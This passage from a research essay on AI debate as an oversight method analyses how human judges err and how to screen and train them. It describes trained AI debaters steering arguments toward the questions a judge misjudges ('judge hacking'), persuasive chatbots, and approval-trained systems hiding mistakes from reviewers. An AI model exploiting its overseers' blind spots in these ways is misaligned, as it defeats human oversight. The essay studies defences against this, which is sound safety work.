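| *K*-Lipschitz | Every answer probability shifts by at most ε | The final probability shifts by less than *K*ε |
| Irving's model | People are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions | The argument survives any placement of the errors |

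It is hard to decide which questions to count in Irving's model. If people are wrong about 1 percent of the questions they ordinarily meet, debaters could ask strange questions that all fall within that 1 percent. Irving noted that researchers can instead count the questions that trained debaters ask, since they can observe these. But they would still need to know how often people get them wrong, and many of the questions have no answer key. Another problem is that the few human answers that bear on any one claim are a tiny fraction of the answers to all possible questions, so the attacker might be allowed to change all of them, and then no argument would survive.

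### Average error and adversarial error

Most research on framing and persuasion measures average susceptibility on problems the experimenters chose, whereas a debate judge faces questions the debaters chose. Suppose one judge always gets 99 percent of possible leaf questions right and the other 1 percent wrong, while a second judge has a 3 percent chance of error on every question. The first judge has the lower average error, but a debater who finds the weak 1 percent can raise that judge's error rate to 100 percent, and cannot raise the second's above 3 percent. With a *ρ* of 4 and a depth of 1, only the second judge is safely within the limit.

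Either debater can steer the argument toward questions the judge is likely to misjudge. In the proof of completeness, an honest Alice always pursues the subclaim about which Bob is most wrong, so Bob can choose where she goes by making his largest error on a subclaim he expects the judge to get wrong. A dishonest Alice has even more control, since she writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue. The *δ* in the calculation therefore has to be the error rate on the leaf questions the debate reaches, which in the worst case is the error rate on the judge's weakest question.

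Charlie Steiner gave an example of this in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Suppose people tend to disbelieve claims with a negative tone and believe claims with a positive one, whatever the facts. Alice can state the same fact in either tone. If Bob predicts what people will say about each version, his probabilities contradict each other and Alice can exploit the contradiction. If he keeps them consistent, people will disagree with him about one of the versions. Irving replied that a systematic bias can spoil the result even without debate, because asking people every leaf question in the whole argument would also give the wrong answer.

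Training makes debaters likely to find such weaknesses. While the judge stays the same, every debate gives the AI systems more evidence about what that judge gets wrong, and training rewards them for using it. Carro and colleagues call this "judge hacking". Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, make a similar argument about AI systems that do safety research. When developers train a system to win human approval, its remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The 2018 digit-guessing demonstration, in which the lies that still worked clustered on a few digits, is a small example of the same process.

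A trait that lowers average susceptibility may therefore do little to protect a judge. If numerate people resist misleading percentages, a debater trained against numerate judges will learn to mislead them without percentages. To protect a judge, a trait must reduce error on the questions where the judge does worst, and almost none of the studies of individual differences measured that.

### Experiments that nobody has run

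*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, calls for experiments with people on how small perturbations affect oversight protocols in practice. The institute says it knows of no earlier work on this question. It also asks researchers to try prover-estimator debate with human participants.

The first tests of the protocol in training used AI models in every role. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions, with larger language models answering the leaf questions. The debaters settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and training did not produce the honest behaviour that the theory predicts. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives and the way such models learn. But they started from a model with only about a billion parameters,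 so the result is weak evidence about far more capable systems. To reflect the stability requirement, they took the majority of several checks at each leaf, which reduces random leaf error but can't make a decomposition more stable.

Perturbation experiments with people would also need to measure stability and leaf error separately. To test stability, researchers could change some of the sub-answers in an argument and see how often the conclusion flips, which doesn't require misleading anyone. To test leaf error, they could take leaf questions with known answers, let a debater trained to win choose among equivalent wordings, and count the wrong replies.

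The second kind of experiment is feasible for shallow debates. If people made no mistakes, 47 independent answers would show with 95 percent confidence that leaf error was below the 6.3 percent limit for a *ρ* of 4 and a depth of 1. A depth of 3 would require 766 such answers. Either result would apply only to the kinds of question tested, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment as the debaters learned to ask new kinds.

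## Screening judges

People differ in how easily an argument misleads them, so the developers of a debate system could test many candidate judges and hire only those who score best. The benefit would depend on how many they reject, how much people differ and how well the test detects the difference.

### What the top tenth gains

Choosing people by their score on a test lowers their average susceptibility by

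*r* × *i* × *s*

where *r* is the strength of the correlation between the score and susceptibility, and *s* is the standard deviation of susceptibility among the candidates. The selection intensity, *i*, is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen people's average score exceeds the average for all candidates. If scores follow a bell curve, it depends only on the share chosen.

| Share of candidates chosen | Selection intensity |
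|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 |
| Top 25% | 1.27 |
| Top 10% | 1.755 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 |

Hiring the top 1 percent instead of the top 10 percent means testing ten times as many people for each judge, but it increases the benefit by only about half.

Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers succeeded 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. That figure is already *r* multiplied by *s*, so the advisers would persuade judges in the top tenth 3.9 × 1.755 = 6.8 points less often. Across the four experiments, the advisers succeeded 71 percent of the time when arguing for false claims, and screening would cut this to about 64 percent.

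This calculation assumes that the relationship is linear up to the top of the scale. It also assumes that a result from students would hold for adults applying for a job, although the students filled in the questionnaire after talking to the adviser and had nothing to gain from a high score. Finally, it applies a result about single advisers to debates, where nobody has measured the effect of the trait.

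Even if all this is true, the screened judges might be no more accurate. Someone who disagrees with an adviser ends up right by resisting a false claim or accepting a true one. Before screening, people resist false claims 29 percent of the time, and the same advisers succeeded 81 percent of the time with true ones. If half the claims are true, people end up right 55 percent of the time. If need for cognition protects equally against true and false claims, screening would raise resistance to false claims to 36 percent but lower acceptance of true ones to about 74 percent, so the average would still be 55 percent.

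### Testing verdicts directly

Developers could measure how far manipulative rhetoric moves a candidate's verdicts, instead of measuring a trait. They would prepare two versions of each debate, with the same facts and the same correct answer, but with a different side using manipulative rhetoric in each. Each candidate would judge many such debates and be scored on how often they sided with the manipulator.

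In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, rhetoric of this kind moved verdicts by 8.6 points on average. Nobody has measured how much people vary around that average. If the standard deviation is 4 points, selecting the top tenth of judges with a trait test that correlates with susceptibility at 0.2 would lower the average shift by 0.2 × 1.755 × 4 = 1.4 points, to 7.2. A direct test with a reliability of 0.5 would correlate with true susceptibility at √0.5, or 0.71, and would lower the average shift by 5.0 points, to 3.6.

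The correlation of 0.2 and the reliability of 0.5 are assumptions too, but the spread between people matters most. If the spread were 2 points instead of 4, the direct test would leave a shift of 6.1 points and the trait test would leave 7.9. If everyone were equally susceptible, no test could reduce the shift.

A reliability of 0.5 would also require a long test, because a single verdict is mostly noise. The next table shows how the result depends on the number of verdicts, assuming the average candidate sides with the manipulator 58.6 percent of the time and the spread is 4 points.

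| Test used to choose the top tenth | Correlation with susceptibility | Shift that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 8.6 points |
| Trait test | 0.20 | 7.2 points |
| 7 verdicts | 0.21 | 7.1 points |
| 20 verdicts | 0.34 | 6.2 points |
| 50 verdicts | 0.50 | 5.1 points |
| 150 verdicts | 0.71 | 3.6 points |
| Perfect test | 1 | 1.6 points |

Under these assumptions, seven verdicts are as informative as the trait test, and each additional verdict adds more information. Asking judges how confident they are, instead of only for a verdict, would probably mean fewer questions are needed, since each answer would carry more information.

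The people chosen would look better on the test than they are, because some of them scored well by luck. If the test had a reliability of 0.5, the top tenth would beat the average by 9.9 points on the test but by only 5.0 points on new debates. Developers would therefore need a second set of debates to find out how good their judges are.

### Faking, cost and new subjects

Anyone who wants a job judging arguments can guess how to respond to "Thinking is not my idea of fun", an item on the need for cognition scale. If one average candidate faked a passing score for every candidate who reached it honestly, half of the people hired would be average, and the 6.8-point benefit would shrink to 3.4.

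Tests with right answers are harder to fake, but candidates can learn the answers to well-known questions such as the bat-and-ball problem, and they can ask a chatbot if the test is online. Eight people in three of Jones and colleagues' experiments admitted to consulting outside sources, although nobody was paying them for correct answers. Applicants for paid work would have more reason to cheat and to hide it.

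Direct tests have the same weakness if the debates leak. AI systems can easily write new ones, but someone has to check that each has a correct answer and that its two versions are equivalent. Candidates who know what the test measures could also avoid being swayed by rhetoric by ignoring the arguments altogether, so the test has to include cases where a good judge should change their verdict.

The main disadvantage of direct tests is their cost. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, paid raters $15 for a session of about an hour. At that rate, if a debate takes five minutes to judge, 150 verdicts take 12.5 hours and cost about $190 per candidate, or $1,900 for each judge hired from the top tenth. Twenty verdicts would cost $250 per judge hired, and a five-minute questionnaire about $12.50. Developers could save money by giving everyone a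 short test and a longer one only to those who do well. Testing judges on leaf questions would also be cheaper than testing them on whole debates, because leaf questions take less time to read.

No one knows whether a good score in one subject predicts good judging in another. On the assumptions above, if susceptibility in physics debates correlated with susceptibility in law debates at less than 0.28, a 150-verdict test in physics would be no better at choosing judges for law than a trait test that correlates at 0.2. Geiger and colleagues found that few framing problems correlated above 0.10, which is a reason for concern, although single problems are much noisier than long tests. Developers could check by testing people in several subjects and seeing whether their scores in all but one predict their score in the last.

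Some of the most important questions have no known answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming. Current proposals for supervising AI assume that one person can judge each subtask of this kind correctly, but Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to keep disagreeing about the hard ones. A direct test can't include these questions, so developers would have to hope that skill on questions with known answers carries over to them.

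### Superforecasters

The best precedent for choosing judges by results is the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, and the project scored their forecasts once the outcomes were known. After each year, it named the top 2 percent "superforecasters" (Tetlock and Dan Gardner, *Superforecasting*, 2015). The project also gave volunteers psychological tests, but it chose the superforecasters by their forecasting record.

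According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, superforecasters stayed accurate for years, whereas lucky guessers would have regressed to the mean. They also did better than many professional forecasters and seemed less prone to cognitive biases.

Individual superforecasters were less consistent than the group. Tetlock and Gardner report that roughly 30 percent of superforecasters fell out of the top 2 percent the following year, though the 70 percent who stayed are far more than chance would produce. The group's lasting lead doesn't come from selection alone, because the project also teamed superforecasters together, which improved their forecasts.

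This is encouraging for direct tests of debate judges, because it shows that a long enough record can identify a lasting skill. But forecasters had a large supply of questions that events would eventually settle, and Irving and Askell note that even then, much of the difficulty was in writing enough good ones. Forecasters also face no opponent who studies them, whereas a debater trained against a group of judges learns what those judges get wrong. A judge's record against last year's debaters might therefore predict later performance less well than a forecaster's record does.

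### Choosing jurors

Courts are a closer parallel to debate, and American lawyers already try to screen the people who will hear their arguments. Before a trial, they question potential jurors and can have some removed. Wealthy clients often pay consultants tens of thousands of dollars or more for advice on whom to remove.

Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, compared consultants with two simple algorithms. In the study, 410 mock jurors completed a questionnaire about their background, experience and attitudes, then read a summary of a wrongful-termination case and decided it. Three consultants read the questionnaires and predicted whether each juror would side with the fired employee or the company. The researchers trained the algorithms on data from 273 of the jurors and compared the algorithms' predictions with the consultants'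 for the other 137.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always predicting a verdict for the employee | 57% |
| Majority vote of three consultants | 69.3% |
| *k*-nearest neighbours, which copies the verdicts of the most similar jurors | 79.6% |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 81.8% |

(The first row follows from the error rates that Murthy and colleagues report.) Both algorithms did significantly better than the consultants. Attitudes accounted for most of the algorithms' success, and adding race and gender did not improve their accuracy. So if developers have several test scores for each candidate, they should probably combine them with a formula instead of relying on an interviewer's impression.

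The study is weak evidence about susceptibility, however, because its algorithm predicted which side a juror would favour, not how easily an argument would move them. One of the most useful questions asked which side would have a harder time convincing the juror in a discrimination case, which is close to asking for the verdict. All the jurors also heard the same case, so the algorithm might be useless for a patent dispute, let alone for questions about science.

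Predicting which way people lean could still help developers choose a panel with equal numbers leaning each way. But an AI debater could use the same predictions to decide what to tell each judge, so developers would have good reason to keep the questionnaires secret.

### People who are right to change their minds

Any test that counts changes of mind as failures will reject some of the best judges. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues where debate raised accuracy, 19 of the 23 people who changed their answer went from wrong to right. Keeping only the 69 people who never changed their answer would have lowered the share of correct final answers from 58 percent to 49 percent, because many of them had started out wrong and stayed wrong.

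Developers could avoid this by scoring discrimination instead. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, provides a measure called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(share of sound arguments accepted) − *z*(share of unsound arguments accepted)

The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A judge who accepts the same share of sound and unsound arguments scores zero, however large that share is. A judge who accepts 80 percent of the sound arguments and 30 percent of the unsound ones scores 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.4.

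Testing whether a judge resists framing but still responds to substance would require two kinds of paired versions. In some pairs only the wording would change, and a good judge would give both versions the same verdict. In others one version would contain a real flaw, such as a miscalculated percentage, and a good judge would reject that version and accept the sound one. A candidate who never changes a verdict would pass the first kind and fail the second. Using both kinds takes more verdicts, and the reliability of the resulting score is unknown.

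### Judges who share their mistakes

Screening also makes judges more alike, and several similar judges may be hardly better than one. For example, if every judge on a panel had scored high on need for cognition, a debater who learned to sound technical might sway them all. Choosing candidates who usually agree with other judges would be even worse, because it would favor people who make the common mistakes.

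Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk, as Carro and colleagues report. Judges who make different errors can be safer as a group than more accurate judges who all make the same ones. Suppose a pool of carefully chosen judges are each wrong about only 2 percent of questions, but all about the same 2 percent. A debater who finds those questions wins every time, however many judges vote. In a more varied pool, any given question might mislead 6 percent of the judges, but different people each time. If three of these judges are drawn at random, the chance that at least two are wrong is only about 1 percent (3 × 0.06² × 0.94 + 0.06³), whichever question the debater chooses. With five judges, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about 0.2 percent.

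A diverse panel of judges helps only with systematic errors that some kinds of people make and others don't. The wording of the disease problem shifts the choices of students, professors and physicians in the same direction, so a panel with one of each would not cancel out the effect.

Most evidence on shared mistakes comes from AI judges, which very often make the same ones. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), errors within single-model juries had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 on one test. Juries that mixed model families were still less accurate than they would have been with independent errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best possible jury of three small models was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes.

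Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. On panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. On diverse panels, the reverse happened. No way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, but human groups did improve, most of all with weighted voting. Nobody seems to have compared screened human panels with deliberately varied ones.

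People may add useful variety to panels that include AI systems. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans, and took the majority view of three people on each item. The errors of these committees correlated with those of an AI model at 0.41, while the errors of two different AI models correlated at 0.60. On 12.7 percent of all items, the committee was right and Claude Sonnet, one of the models, was wrong. Sonnet alone scored 65.3 percent, so someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the committee would have scored 78.0 percent.

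Shi and colleagues tested rules for deciding whether to trust people or a model, using 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below whichever source was better by itself. Help from an AI system also made people's errors more like the model's. On items that Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7 percent of the time without help, but only 20.6 percent when they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. Giving every judge the same AI assistant could therefore undo much of the benefit of choosing varied judges.

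The pool of candidates also has to be varied. *Adversarial Selection* (2026) proposes a way of picking juries that should make them more representative of the people they are drawn from, but it cites evidence that unequal representation on American juries closely follows inequalities in the pool of potential jurors. Developers who recruit only students or online workers will have the same problem.

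Developers could get some of both ability and variety by using a direct test to reject the weaker half of the candidates, then picking people from the rest who get different questions wrong. With the 150-verdict test, keeping the top half would lower the average shift from 8.6 to about 6.3 points. Keeping only the top tenth would lower it to 3.6, but would leave a fifth as many people to choose from. Both steps depend on knowing which questions each candidate misjudges, which a direct test shows and a need for cognition score does not.

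## Training judges

Developers could try to improve the judges they already have instead of testing ten candidates to hire one. Researchers have trained students, forecasters and online workers to resist biases, but almost none of this training was practice at judging between two opponents.

### Writing before choosing

The easiest method is to have people write before they answer. In 1997 experiments by Sieck and Yates, some participants wrote a memo to themselves with the best arguments for the option they planned to choose. Others knew only that they would have to write about their choice afterwards, and a control group wrote nothing (Sieck, *A Simple Way to Make Good Decisions*). In *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, Woodhead (2006) treats the framing effect as eliminated on the disease problem among those who wrote first, although an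 18-point gap remained. Writing did not eliminate the effect on a problem about a scholarship.

The memo writers were also more confident in their choices, which is a drawback for a debate judge still partly influenced by the frame. This isn't surprising, since the memo argues for an option the writer has already picked. A memo arguing for the other side would probably be safer. Results for shorter justifications are mixed. They made no difference in LeBoeuf and Shafir's seven problems. Among people who gave reasons, Takemura found no framing effect in one experiment but a 27-point gap in another.

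Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, gave 102 students three medical vignettes and had some of them list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. The control group showed a framing effect in two of the vignettes, and the students who made lists showed it in neither.

As with Smith and Levin's high and low scorers, this doesn't show that the two groups differed. Woodhead's thesis, which used the same method with 63 younger and 61 older adults, gives the raw percentages. The table shows how much more popular surgery was, in percentage points, under the survival wording than under the mortality wording.

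| How the results were given | Younger, no list | Younger, list | Older, no list | Older, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running totals | 37.5 | 22.0 | −0.5 | 44.7 |
| Separate figures for each period | 37.5 | 16.7 | 42.8 | 40.1 |
| Life expectancy | 6.2 | 17.5 | 23.3 | 17.1 |

Woodhead concluded that listing worked for younger adults, whose framing effects were no longer significant. But only about 16 people saw each wording in each condition, so the fall from 37.5 to 22.0 points has a standard error of about 24 points. Both this fall and the rise among older adults could easily be due to chance. Older adults often wrote about what had happened to friends or relatives instead of using the figures they were given, which suggests that prompting people to think doesn't ensure that they consider the relevant information.

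One practical advantage of prompts is that their effects don't need to last or carry over to new tasks, because developers can put the same prompt into every debate.

### Games and videos

The best-known debiasing course is a detective game. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two such games, which took about an hour, with half-hour videos about the same biases. In one game, the player looks for a missing neighbour and makes judgments on limited evidence. After each level, experts explain the biases, and the player sees how biased their decisions were and does practice problems with immediate feedback. The videos gave definitions, examples and advice, but no practice or feedback.

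The training covered six biases, but not framing. The first experiment addressed confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others) and the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation. The second addressed judging probability by resemblance to a typical case, assuming that other people think as one does, and anchoring. In the first experiment 243 people completed the training session, and in the second 238 did. About 80 percent of them took a later test online.

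| Training | Fall in bias score straight afterwards | Fall in bias score at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

These are large effects for so little training. However, there was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from having taken a similar test before. Practice with the test can't explain why the games worked better than the videos overall, but the games also lasted twice as long, so their advantage may not be due entirely to feedback. For anchoring, the bias in this set most like a debater's trick, the video worked as well as the game.

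The training carried over to unfamiliar types of problems. The researchers tested confirmation bias in six ways, only three of which the game taught. On the other three, players improved by 0.79 standard deviations immediately after playing and were still 0.65 better after eight weeks. This is evidence that training transfers within one bias, but not that it transfers from one bias to another.

Recognizing a bias was different from avoiding it. Immediately after training in the first experiment, people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on a quiz about recognizing biases, while those who had played the game scored 59. Yet the game players' own answers became less biased.

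*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the first game would help people who didn't know they were being tested. Business students in Paris played the game, and in an unrelated class they solved a case about whether a racing team should enter a race despite a risk of engine failure. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students had to compare two graphs drawn to different scales to see that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold.

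Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8 percent chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of the 108 who hadn't. The difference is 13 points, with a margin of error of about 11. Students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier did about as well as those who had trained within 11 days. Some copies of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* give the reduction in the share who chose to race as 29 percent, but the publisher's abstract gives 19 percent, which matches the raw figures.

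The students chose their own training dates, so the groups might have differed from the start. But Sellier and colleagues found a larger gap, 48 versus 73 percent, among the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case. Scores on the cognitive reflection test did not predict who chose to race.

This result only partly answers the worry that debiasing makes people overcorrect. According to an article on PsyPost, it answers the worry because trained students chose the better option more often. But the better option in this case was to withdraw, so students whom the game had only made more cautious would also have chosen it more often. The trained students were less confident in their decisions. A second case, in which the engine was safe and racing was right, would have distinguished better judgment from caution.

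### Statistics and forecasting

One training study did target framing. In *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, Borracci, Arribalzaga and colleagues taught effect size, probability and sampling to 195 medical students and residents and found smaller framing effects. This fits the idea that numerate people resist framing by converting one description into the other. Such training probably helps less when a debater's misleading wording contains no numbers.

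The Good Judgment Project provides the strongest evidence that a short course can improve judgment on real questions. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four annual tournaments, with questions about events such as a Russian missile test. The project randomly assigned volunteers to either no training or a course that took less than an hour. The course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average independent estimates, to update in proportion to the evidence, and to watch for common biases. Later versions added advice on political reasoning.

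The project measured accuracy with Brier scores. A forecast's score is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the probability given and the result (1 if the outcome happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Training improved these scores by 6 to 11 percent. An 11 percent improvement is about the difference between someone who always says 70 percent and is right 70 percent of the time, which scores 0.42, and someone who always says 75 percent and is right 75 percent of the time, which scores 0.375.

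The benefit appeared in all four tournaments, each lasting eight to ten months, and across very different subjects. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that probability training improved both calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time. Resolution, the closest thing in forecasting to discrimination, means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Teaching people only to hedge might improve calibration, but it wouldn't improve resolution.

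All the forecasters, trained or not, could see their scores and ranks. The experiment therefore measured the effect of an hour of instruction only in people who also got feedback. The instruction might do less for people who never learn how they did.

### Inoculation against rhetoric

Inoculation, or "prebunking", means showing people weakened examples of a manipulative technique so they can recognize it later. It is often a game about fake news. For debate judges, the examples might be padded arguments, false dilemmas or needless jargon.

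An inoculation course could seem to work just by making people more skeptical of all claims. Suppose people accept 80 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones before a course, and 65 percent and 24 percent afterwards. If researchers tested only false claims, they would report that the course had cut errors by 40 percent. But *d*′, which measures how well people tell true claims from false ones, is about 1.1 both before and after, so that ability hasn't improved.

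Recognizing manipulative techniques isn't enough in a debate either, since spotting the manipulator didn't make judges of the detective debates more accurate. Inoculation should teach judges to set the rhetoric aside and examine the remaining argument, instead of voting against whoever used the rhetoric. Trainers could reinforce this by including many examples in which the manipulative debater is right.

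### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of protection against AI persuasion, a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic in which people act as a language model going through training. They predict the next word of a text, then imitate example answers, including persuasive messages about losing weight. Finally, they choose between pairs of responses to earn a reward. The tutorial also shows how models use emotional appeals and tailor messages to the reader.

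About half of the 274 American participants watched a video on the history of AI instead of the training. Everyone then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money for no particular reason, and one recommended hotels while promoting certain ones. No real money changed hands.

The tutorial multiplied the odds of being persuaded by 0.58 (95 percent interval 0.34 to 0.99). If a chatbot would otherwise persuade half of its listeners, the tutorial would reduce that share to about 37 percent (plausible range 25 to almost 50 percent). The effect was only just significant (*p* = 0.045), and Fan and colleagues did not test whether it lasted.

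People who had done the tutorial were less persuaded by the charity and the hotels, as well as by the swindle, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may build general resistance. They also point to signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group did ($72 against $63) and less to the swindler ($43 against $61). These averages leave out everyone who refused, so they are weak evidence. People who had done the tutorial also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, although they were less likely to book the hotel it promoted.

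It isn't clear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's self-rated understanding of AI, but that understanding did not predict who resisted. The tutorial lowered trust in AI no more than the video did. Because the mechanism is unclear, it is hard to predict whether the effect would carry over to a debate, where distrusting AI in general gives no reason to prefer either side.

### Checklists and structured scoring

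A checklist can remind judges of what they learned. The Good Judgment Project condensed its lessons into acronyms for this purpose, including CHAMP, which stood for comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. But forecasters learned the acronyms as part of a course, and Chang and colleagues could not tell which parts of it helped.

A useful checklist for debate judges would include specific tasks, such as restating every percentage the other way round or saying which fact would change the verdict. Simon and colleagues found that writing out the options helped only people high in need for cognition, which suggests that some judges will complete the checklist without thinking it through.

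Structured scoring goes further by having the judge rate each claim separately and then combining the ratings with a formula. Simple mathematical models have done better than trained professionals at parole decisions and personnel evaluations, according to Morewedge and colleagues. However, developers need cases with known outcomes to choose and check the formula's weights. A debater trained against a fixed scoring sheet would also learn to score well on it even when its answer was false.

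### Why feedback is the hard part

People seem to need feedback to learn how much to trust an adviser or themselves. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who never saw the correct answers relied on a consistently wrong adviser about as much as on a consistently right one. Earlier research with human advisers found some exceptions, such as when the adviser's guesses were much less accurate than the person's own. A debate judge knows less than the debaters, so the judge can't count on such an exception.

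The videos show that instruction can reduce some biases without feedback. Calibration is harder to teach, and even calibration learned from good feedback may not carry over to other subjects. Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Similarly, a judge might learn from a thousand physics debates to be right 80 percent of the time when "80 percent sure", but only about physics.

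The obvious substitutes for a correct answer all have problems. If trainers reward agreement with other judges, judges will learn to predict the majority, including its mistakes. If an AI system supplies the answers, judges will learn the errors they are supposed to catch. Trainers can wait for events to settle some forecasts, but not questions such as whether a proof is sound.

If a judge reaches different verdicts on two equivalent versions of a debate, at least one verdict is wrong, and trainers can point this out without knowing which. They could therefore train consistency even on questions nobody can answer. But a judge can also become consistent by sticking to a first impression, as LeBoeuf and Shafir's thoughtful students did, so judges would also need practice on questions with known answers.

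### A course built on known answers

The questions for such a course should have settled answers that trainees don't already know. The 30 questions used by Jones and colleagues are a good model. The team chose questions that people tended to get wrong and would find plenty to say about. In a pilot, 90 other students got 47 percent right, with an average confidence of 64 percent. A course would need many more questions, in several subjects, because trainees would soon remember the answers to 30.

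In each exercise, two AI debaters would argue for opposite answers, with the speaking order and the use of manipulative rhetoric assigned at random. The trainee would give a probability for each answer, then see the correct one and an explanation of where the argument for the wrong answer failed. Some debates would return days later, either reworded or with a real flaw added. Towards the end, trainers would stop showing the answers and move to subjects the course hadn't covered, since judges will have to work under those conditions.

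To test the course, researchers should randomly assign people either to take it or to spend the same time judging debates without feedback. The course works if the people who took it change fewer verdicts than the other group when only the wording changes, accept sound arguments at least as often, and accept flawed ones no more often. People sometimes change their minds when they judge an identical debate twice, so the test should include some exact repeats to show how many changes the wording causes.

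Showing that the course doesn't make people reject more sound arguments would take more data than showing that it makes their verdicts depend less on wording. If rewording changed 20 percent of verdicts without the course and 12 percent with it, about 330 reworded pairs per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If both groups accepted 80 percent of sound arguments, it would take about 790 verdicts per group to have the same chance of ruling out a drop of more than 5 points. Both figures assume independent verdicts, but each person would give several, so the numbers needed would be higher. Still, a hundred people per group could probably give enough verdicts in a few hours each.

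Researchers should repeat the test two or three months later, as Morewedge and colleagues did, using new subjects. They should also train a fresh set of debaters against people who have taken the course. Otherwise, passing the test would show only that the judges had learned to resist the old debaters' methods.
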